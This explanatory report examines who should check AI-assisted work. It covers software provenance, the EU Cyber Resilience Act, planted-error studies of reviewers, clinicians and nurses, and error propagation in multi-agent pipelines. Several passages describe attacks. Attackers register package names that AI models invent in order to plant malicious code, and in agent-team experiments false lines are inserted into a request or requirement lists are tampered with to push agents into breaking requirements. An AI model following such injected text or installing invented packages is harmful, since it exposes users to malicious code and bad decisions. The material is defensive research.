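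Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a security framework that addresses this gap through provenance, a record of which source code, build service and settings produced a file. At Build Level 1, the project supplies this record. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it, so any later change invalidates the signature. At Level 3, the service also isolates each build and prevents it from accessing the signing key, which makes the record hard to forge, even for a maintainer.

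The registry or the company still has to compare the record with what it expected, such as the address of the project's official code. The record is also no evidence of quality, because the build service will build and sign an AI-written bug like any other code if the contributor and the maintainer miss it. curl also makes its releases reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them from the source and check whether the files match.

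A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. It lets a company find out quickly whether a newly announced flaw affects its products, though it does not reveal unknown flaws. In early December 2026, curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting to be published with its next release. A company without such a list would have to search every product for copies of curl.

### Invented package names

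AI models sometimes write code that requires a package that does not exist. This error is harmless while the installation fails, but an attacker who learns the package's name can register it and upload malicious code. The installation then succeeds, and the package looks genuine because it is in the registry, much as an entry in Google Scholar can make a fake paper look real.

Attackers need package names that models invent repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the invented names came back every time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones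 may invent fewer names.

The producer of the malicious package is the attacker, so a duty on producers is useless here. The installing user can check the package's age, its publisher and whether any trustworthy documentation mentions it. A company can allow only packages from an approved list, or block packages that are only a few days old. If a pull request includes the package name, the maintainer reviewing it can make the same checks as the user. A registry could protect all of them by finding out which names models often invent and reserving those names.

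### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts the duty to check components on the company that sells the finished product. Manufacturers of software and connected devices must exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This applies even to free components whose authors have no business relationship with the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also keep a bill of materials that covers at least the components they include directly.

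The act exempts people who contribute to open-source projects they do not run, and authors who publish software non-commercially. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

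This division makes sense because the manufacturer earns money from the product and knows what it is for, while the author of a free component may not know that the product exists. But many manufacturers will examine the same component, each at its own expense.

Manufacturers must also report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it, which could add to the many reports maintainers already receive. Stenberg already gets duplicates because several people run the same tools on the same code. However, a manufacturer that has written a fix must share it with the maintainer. That would help curl, since the reports it receives rarely include one.

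## Which divisions of the duty catch the most errors?

No published study appears to compare all four divisions of the duty on the same AI-assisted work. Researchers could do this by planting the same errors in a set of documents, assigning the duty to the producer, the recipient, both or a gatekeeper, and counting the errors missed under each arrangement. The closest evidence comes from a university course, medical journals and hospitals. Most of it concerns recipients and second checkers, because researchers can plant errors in work that people receive but rarely see what a producer corrected before sending it.

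### A tutor who checked before release

At a British business school, a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that works from documents its user uploads, to make podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides for a first-year economics course. A teaching assistant checked everything against the course materials and redid whatever was vague or irrelevant before releasing anything to students. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) examined what happened to exam marks.

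The course covers microeconomics and macroeconomics, which carry 50 marks each in a single exam. Students received the AI materials only for macroeconomics, and only in 2024/25. Dang and Nguyen compared that year's 85 students with the previous year's 85, using each student's score on both halves, for a total of 340 scores.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark in macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
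| Average mark in microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Macroeconomics marks below 60% | 23.5% | 10.6% | −12.9 points |
| Microeconomics marks below 60% | 7.1% | 18.8% | +11.8 points |

On this comparison, the materials raised the average mark by 2.34 out of 50. They also cut the share of marks below 60%, a grade boundary many British employers use, by 24.7 percentage points. About three quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students.

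The study can't show how much of this was due to the checking, because no group received the same materials unchecked. The podcasts might have helped just as much without a tutor's corrections. Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics, which would raise one set of marks and lower the other. Without the five students who did worst in macroeconomics in 2023/24, the average gain falls to 1.56 marks and is no longer statistically significant, although the drop in marks below 60% holds up. Dang and Nguyen did not count the errors that the assistant corrected, so there is no catch rate.

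Dang and Nguyen's explanation for the pattern is still useful. They use "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort people need to tell good AI output from bad before they can learn from it. Students who know the subject can do this fairly easily, while those who most need help are the least able to. So if recipients have to check AI output, the benefits go mainly to people who already know the subject. They cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from AI. Strong performers did better with it and weak ones did worse, although both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. The groups differed in which advice they acted on.

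The example of twenty recipients assumed that all were equally good at checking. In practice, the weakest recipients would catch the fewest errors and suffer the most from them, which adds a fairness argument to the one about cost.

This course also supports the argument that checking takes less total time when the producer does it. The assistant estimated that producing and checking the materials took 2.5 hours over five weeks. If each of the 85 students had spent that long checking them, the total would have been over 212 hours.

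### What reviewers find in flawed papers

Peer reviewers are recipients who advise a gatekeeper, the journal. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, a catch rate of 25%.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers with nine major errors in each. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or between 29% and 33%. Some reviewers received brief training after the first paper, but it made little difference.

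A low catch rate does not always lead to a bad decision, since one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with under 40% of the others. But reviewers therefore tended to find the same flaw. Three reviewers who each caught 30% of errors would catch 66% between them if their misses were unrelated, so real panels probably catch less.

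AI reviewers do better in tests of this kind. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, while the weakest system, a commercial tool, caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The BMJ's reviewers read different papers with different errors, so these results don't prove that AI would have beaten them, but the gap is large.

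Looking up cited papers helped catch errors in astrophysics but not in machine learning. One of Zubeldia and colleagues' systems has to fetch and read these papers. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the errors about what the papers had shown, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the AI models had already learned the literature.

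Real papers also contain errors that both authors and reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in papers already published by leading AI conferences and a journal. Human experts reviewed 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). These results don't show what share of errors peer review misses.

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, he had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures. Omissions are a good reason to give the producer at least part of the duty, because the producer is more likely to know what the work left out.

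### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Reviewers expect to find errors, but someone who asks an AI system for help may accept a wrong answer despite knowing better, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Medicine has some of the best experiments on this, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors each worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the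 three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases averaged about 28 points.

All of these doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

Expertise helps more, as Dang and Nguyen's account would predict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

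| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases would not have seen how differently they handled wrong ones. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also found that more senior trainees were better at resisting misleading AI estimates.

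Citations should make an answer easier to verify, but they can also make a wrong one more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

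The danger arose when the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. In these cases, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors' doubts about an answer may have affected how they judged its sources. Still, these recipients had looked at the sources, as a duty to verify would require, and the sources misled some of them.

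Trials with many wrong AI answers may exaggerate the problem. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used an AI system that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and they made a diagnosis worse by adopting its error in just 12. The Pakistani trial planted errors in half of its cases, and Dratsch and colleagues planted them in 30% of their later cases, so their results are better estimates of what happens when the AI is wrong than of how much harm it does in normal use.

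But a more accurate system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss things that rarely occur. It also warns that higher volume can cancel out better quality. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will approve one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

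### Two nurses and one dose

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check details such as the drug, the dose and the patient before certain drugs are given. The benefit seems modest. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a classic study recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If the second nurse had caught 60% of the errors the first one missed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.2.

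One reason is that the second check is rarely independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check. In 92.5% of these, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she expected. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. Required double checks made no significant difference to the number of errors, and each took an average of 6.4 minutes.

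When nurses did a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have picked moments when they were unsure and a colleague had time to concentrate, or the nurses who asked for a second opinion may have been more careful in general. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

Experts disagree about double checks in hospitals. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checkers are better than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that most of the studies had not distinguished independent checks, in which each person works without knowing the other's result, from primed ones. The institute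 recommends fewer double checks, done independently and reserved for the most dangerous drugs and tasks.

The best support for this comes from *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), which planted errors in a simulated patient's care. According to ISMP, pairs of nurses were better than single nurses at noticing a wrong vial and, by a smaller margin, a wrong dose. However, some senior nurses talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error. A second checker with more authority can therefore catch errors the first one missed, but can also stop the first from acting on errors they suspected.

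It is harder to establish whether people relax because they know somebody else will check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warn that double-checking may shift responsibility between the two nurses, so that each is less attentive. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff in children's wards, calls the primed checks there "performative at best". One nurse saw little point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the typical participant carried out one of the seven steps in a double check.

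These studies are consistent with people relaxing when someone else also checks, but they don't isolate that effect. Nurses also skip checks because they are busy, get interrupted or can't find a free colleague. Dang and Nguyen's students reacted differently to the label stating that someone had verified the materials. One said she had been waiting for a mistake until she saw the label and then "relaxed and actually learned". Another said the label made him more critical, because he could stop wondering whether the material was right and ask deeper questions. A better test would give people the same work with the same errors and tell only half of them that a second person will check it.

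### When two checks miss the same errors

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails on the same errors as the first. If the two escape rates are m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that gets past both checks is:

joint escape = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If the checks are independent, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to the product of the two escape rates. ρ is positive if an error that gets past the first checker is more likely than other errors to get past the second.

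In the worked example of a document with twenty recipients, the producer's check misses 20% of errors and a recipient's check misses 40%, so together they miss 8% if they are independent. If their misses are correlated with ρ = 0.5, they miss about 18%, hardly better than the producer's check alone. The recipient then catches only 11% of the errors that the producer missed, instead of 60%.

Who should check therefore depends on ρ. With losses of 5,000 per recipient, checking by both sides would cost 710 in total if the checks were independent, compared with 1,010 if only the producer checked. When ρ is 0.5, checking by both sides costs about 1,200, so only the producer should check. The two arrangements cost the same when ρ is about 0.31.

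Checking by both parties catches fewer errors if the producer becomes careless because recipients will check too. Suppose the producer misses 40% of errors instead of 20%. If the two checks were independent, only 16% of errors would get through both. But with ρ at 0.5, 28% would get through, which is more than the 20% that would escape a careful producer checking alone.

Two checkers can tend to miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each checker catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each checker then misses 40% overall. If their misses were unrelated, 16% of errors would escape both. Instead, 25% do, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

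*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) traces this point to software research from the 1980s. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Amoei and colleagues argue that hospitals should measure how often their own doctors and AI systems fail on the same cases before using the two together.

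In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1. When errors are rare, a correlation this small can therefore double the number that get past both. The correlation is also hard to measure, because independent checkers would share only about seven errors in 1,000 cases.

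The order of work also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a doctor and an AI model both suggested diagnoses. The model's list included every one of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A recipient who wants an independent check from an AI model should therefore withhold the producer's conclusion until the model has reached its own. Amoei and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

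Litvak's test suggests that different AI models miss some of the same errors. Running the same model three times on a paper found no additional errors, while combining different systems raised the number caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If their misses had been unrelated, five tools from five different companies would have left about two errors, but all the systems together left seven.

Combining systems also creates work, because someone would have to go through all the comments. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and he did not measure how many were false alarms.

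A different kind of check may catch more errors than another opinion. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers put a visible defect, such as out-of-date information, into each of 24 files of evidence about computer networks. Two AI models asked to verify the files accepted all 24, while a simple program with fixed rules rejected all 24. The researchers had written the rules for exactly those defects, so the program would not catch a new kind of error. But many AI errors, including fabricated citations, are of a known kind.

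### Whether accountability makes people check

Evidence that a duty to verify makes people check is scarcer than one might expect. In Godlee and colleagues' experiment, some reviewers had to sign their reports and others stayed anonymous. Those who signed found an average of 1.7 or 1.8 of the paper's eight weaknesses, depending on whether they knew who wrote it, and the anonymous reviewers found 2.1 or 1.9. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gave no evidence that signing made reviewers better at finding errors.

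But a signature alone creates little accountability. Nothing happened to a reviewer who missed seven of the eight weaknesses, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief that cites fake cases can face a large fine. The reviewers may also have been trying their best. A penalty can make people do checks they would otherwise skip, such as looking up a case, but it is less likely to help them notice a subtle flaw in a study's design.

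Interviews with people who use AI at work suggest that having to defend a claim makes them check it. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which covers small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seemed quite correct, they had to find "the reference points to defend what it has outputted". Participants said they checked mainly when someone outside might challenge the work, though they may have exaggerated how careful they were.

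The number of recorded court cases involving fabricated citations kept growing for years after the first fines, but so did the use of AI, so court records don't establish which division of the duty catches the most errors.

The hospital studies show how a duty to verify can fail even when people comply with it. Nurses carried out more than nine in ten of the required double checks in some form, but almost none were independent. Managers could easily see whether a second nurse had signed to confirm the dose, as the rule required, but not whether she had worked it out herself. A duty to verify AI output could fail in the same way if it only requires a statement that someone has checked. Auditing rules partly address this problem by requiring auditors to keep records that let an inspector see what they tested.

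None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to face a real penalty for the AI errors they passed on. A large company could run such an experiment by planting errors in AI-assisted work, telling some teams, chosen at random, that their pay depends on catching the errors, and comparing how many each team misses.

### The four fields compared

Having both parties check will catch the most errors if the two checks are independent and neither party relaxes. Auditors try hardest to meet these conditions, but there are no catch rates to show whether they succeed. Science publishing has the best measurements, partly because researchers can search millions of published references and plant errors in manuscripts, but hardly any of the moderators and reviewers they studied had a duty to verify.

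| Field | Who must check | Who checks in practice | What they catch | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Whoever signs the filing | Many signers, some opponents, and judges when something looks wrong | Unknown; a public database lists 2,334 cases | Weak, because it covers only errors that courts noticed and wrote about |
| Science publishing | Authors | Authors unevenly; reviewers seldom look up references; some conferences use software | arXiv's moderators stop about 21% of invented references; journals remove about 15% of those in preprints they publish; reviewers find 25% to 33% of planted flaws | Fairly firm for moderators, journals and reviewers; almost nothing on what authors catch before submission |
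| Financial auditing | The company's managers, then the auditor | Both, with inspectors checking a selection of audits | Unknown; inspectors found too little evidence behind 8% of the Big Four audits they selected in 2025 | Moderate on whether auditors did their work, weak on how many errors they catch |
| Software | Contributors under project rules; companies that sell products in the EU, mostly from December 2027 | Contributors unevenly; maintainers and automated tests | Unknown for human review; maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass automated tests | Moderate for tests, weak for human review |

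## What happens to errors when AI agents pass work to one another?

When AI agents pass work to one another, one agent's error can reach the final output in a form that is harder to recognise. In a pipeline, where each agent works on the previous one's output, an agent often receives only text, without the documents behind it, so it cannot verify the text even if instructed to. Recent experiments suggest that comparing work with reliable data at the handoffs removes most planted errors, but some headline results exaggerate the benefit of checking early.

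### One wrong figure in four steps

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) give an example of four AI agents producing a report on Boeing. The researcher agent reports from the company's filings that its cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer describes this as "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The reviewer cannot see the filings, so it checks only whether the report is internally consistent, and approves it.

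A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs actually fell by 4%, and the report explains a rise that never happened. Looking up one number would have exposed the researcher's error. Checking the 8.3% requires finding two numbers and redoing the calculation, and checking the sentence about supply chains requires evaluating an explanation as well.

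### The Snowball experiment

Singh and Pawar, who presented their work at an ICML conference workshop, built this pipeline with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it 140 questions about companies' financial filings. After the researcher agent answered, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

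Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, flagged whatever looked suspicious, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference data.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found | Errors at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
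| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest fall came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned plain numbers into growth rates and ratios. The reviewer's step made little difference. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline itself hides errors, because both checkers missed 23.7% of them in the final output.

Part of the fall may have a more harmless cause, which is that some errors disappeared before the check. In a later experiment with a different model, 39.3% of the planted errors were missing from the final report even though nobody had checked anything, presumably because the agents had left those numbers out. The first experiment appears to count such cases as misses, so it may overstate how much harder the remaining errors were to recognise.

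The later experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements: no check, a check after the last agent, and a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate was a program that ran before the next agent started, compared the numbers with reference data, and passed corrections to that agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
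| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The quality score fell mainly because agents did not always use the corrections. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong number disappeared but the right one did not replace it. The score also measured only whether a report was internally consistent, so a fluent report full of false figures could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

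### How much of the difference is timing

Singh and Pawar's experiment does not establish their claim that "When you verify matters more than whether you verify," because the gates sent corrections to an agent that could use them, while the check at the end could flag an error but not change the report. The 2.3-point difference between that check and no check is therefore presumably due to chance.

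A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final output, so correcting all of those would have left at most 32.9%. This is a rough estimate, since the two experiments used different models and slightly different matching rules. It suggests that early gates do better than a final check, but by much less than the 42 points in the table. Early correction also avoids the need to redo calculations and sentences built on a wrong number.

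The gates also had reference values for the questions the agents were answering. A real company would more often have only the filings, and would have to find each number in them before comparing anything.

The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The later gates found few new errors because they compared the same kind of data in the same way. Singh and Pawar nevertheless multiply the three gates' escape rates (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive. This calculation assumes the gates' misses are unrelated, but 23.1% of the errors got past all three. Only 16.2% remained in the final report, probably because some of the errors the gates missed dropped out along the way.

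The third gate's escape rate of 89.3% is also misleading. It appears to be a share of all 346 errors, although only 24.6% of them were still in the text by then. The gate caught about 43% of those.

Later gates may have helped beyond catching new errors. The first gate flagged three quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% of all errors remained in the analyst's output, so the analyst must have ignored many corrections. After the second gate, the share fell to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% in the pipeline without checks. Repeating a correction may have led the next agent to use it. Singh and Pawar recommend spending on the first gate before the others, but they did not test a pipeline that had only the first.

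The models in these experiments are well behind those of late 2026, and the planted errors were large. The gates ignored differences below 2%, so they would miss small errors. Singh and Pawar also did not test passing numbers in labelled fields with their sources attached, which might stop errors from changing form.

### When later agents revise the same answer

Errors can shrink as work passes along a chain of models. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), chains of two or three models answered questions on ten subjects, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale of 0 to 1. Of the changes to individual claims from one model to the next, 54.6% corrected or weakened an unsupported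 claim, and 7.3% made one worse.

This is weak evidence that extra agents help. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Meta's Llama 3 70B always went third, so the score may have fallen simply because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, while a single model scored 0.792. About 15% of the traced changes deleted a claim or spoiled a correct one, so the chain reduced unsupported claims partly by leaving claims out.

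The tasks also differed, which probably matters. Jamshidi and colleagues' models rewrote an answer to a question they were all given, so a wrong claim kept its original form and a later model could recognise it. The analyst in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had to produce something new from a number it could not look up.

### Fixed rules at the handoff

A business can also write down what must stay true at every handoff and have an ordinary program enforce it. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes commercial software that works this way. In one demonstration, the contract allows a 10% discount and a pricing agent applies 40%. The arithmetic on the invoice is correct, so a check for internal consistency would find nothing wrong, but the software blocks the handoff because the discount breaks the contract. In an insurance test, the software stopped a payment of €1,310 where the policy allowed €810.

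Elina, who works for the company behind the Maat software, tested it in 522 trials of six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the trials included planted errors in the data. The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved results in all six workflows, but an audit after publication showed that the scoring for three of them had counted any early halt as a success.

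Elina reviewed all 94 halts by hand. The software had stopped a planted error in 45 cases and an error that nobody had planted in 13. One halt was a justified request for help. The other 35 were false alarms, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, leaving out unexplained halts | Change in score, counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
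| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

An unexplained halt is one that the corrected scoring could not link to a specific error. Excluding these halts makes the software look better, because it removes the runs in which the software did the most harm. In hospital triage, it also leaves only 9 of 25 comparisons. Counting every unexplained halt as a failure may be too harsh, because a person could review the halted work and release it. But that review would take time, and a gate that stops correct work delays every agent after it.

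The false alarms came from faulty rules and settings in the software. For example, it treated "no known allergies" as a missing answer and compared correctly refused insurance claims with the payout for valid ones. An unchanging program repeats such a mistake in the same way every time, which makes it easier to find, but somebody has to check the rules before relying on them. Elina has since corrected the faults but has tested the corrections only on saved outputs. Even with perfect rules, the software would miss any false statement that didn't break one.

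### Instructions that get lost between agents

Agents can also lose track of what the user asked for. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 48 invented office tasks, such as setting up access to a computer system. Only the first agent saw the user's request. It briefed two others, each of which proposed part of the answer, and a fourth merged their proposals into a decision. Every request contained two mandatory requirements, mixed in with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft rule.

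The researchers compared three kinds of handoff. In the first two, the first agent passed on the requirements as free text or in structured fields. In the third, it had to supply an exact quotation from the request for each requirement, along with a rule that a program could test. A program signed this list, so that any later change would show, and tested the final decision against it. If the decision failed, the team had one chance to fix it, after which the program refused to carry it out. These are the results when nobody tampered with anything:

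| Model | Handoff | Broke a requirement | Met them all | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Structured fields | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed list | 14.6% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured fields | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed list | 11.1% | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured fields | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0% |
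| gemma-4-12b | Signed list | 16.7% | 77.8% | 5.6% |

With Qwen3-8B, the signed list prevented many bad decisions but produced no more good ones than structured fields did. The other two models broke slightly more requirements with the list than without it, because the first agent recorded some requirements wrongly and the program enforced those mistakes. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, it never carried out a decision that broke a requirement. All three models are small, and stronger ones might write better lists but might also need them less.

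Signing the list protected it from tampering between agents. When a program altered a requirement between the first agent and the others, Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list and in none with a signed one, because the system rejected the altered lists. But a signature shows only that the list hasn't changed since the program signed it, not that it is correct. When the researchers added a false line to the request before the first agent read it, the violation rate with a signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b.

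Chen and colleagues then designed a gate that checks the list before the program signs it. On the recorded runs, it stopped every violation caused by the false lines, but it also blocked 11.1% to 45.8% of honest requests, depending on the model. The researchers based the gate's word lists partly on the wording of their own attacks, so it would probably stop fewer attacks in practice.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

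Singh and Pawar's data also show how often AI models from different companies miss the same errors. They had four models look for the 346 planted errors in the researcher agent's output, without access to the filings. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, found 87.0% and missed 45. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 72.5% of all errors, but only 15 of the 45 Qwen3.5 missed. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 75.7% of all errors and 20 of those 45.

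Each pair of the four models missed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many of the same errors as they would have if their misses were unrelated, probably because some false numbers look reasonable to any reader who lacks the source. The models found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher. Adding more models without the filings does little to catch these errors, just as the lawyer who ran his brief through three more chatbots gained no access to the cases it cited.

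In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gpt-oss-20b team had a second model call to check the final decision, but this checker received the requirements only after someone had altered them. The team still broke a requirement in 83.3% of runs, the same rate as without the checker. In Qwen3-8B runs where an attacker fed false instructions to other agents but left the list of requirements unchanged, a model checker caught 59.0% of the bad decisions and raised more false alarms than the program, which caught 78.7%.

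It is less clear whether models overlook their own errors more often than other models' errors. Jamshidi and colleagues found that a model revising its own answer reduced the score for unsupported claims to 0.371, compared with 0.272 for the three-model chain. Models overlooking their own errors could explain this difference, but so could Llama's position at the end of the three-model chains. Litvak's repeated runs of one AI reviewer do not resolve this either, because the errors were not the model's own. Researchers could test this by having two models check both their own errors and each other's. Adding more models from each company would also show whether models from the same company miss the same errors more often than models from different companies do.

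Choosing a different model for independence can also lower performance if that model is weaker. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher.

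### What a central checker changes

Kim and colleagues' main experiment compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software repair. In its best-known result, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers.

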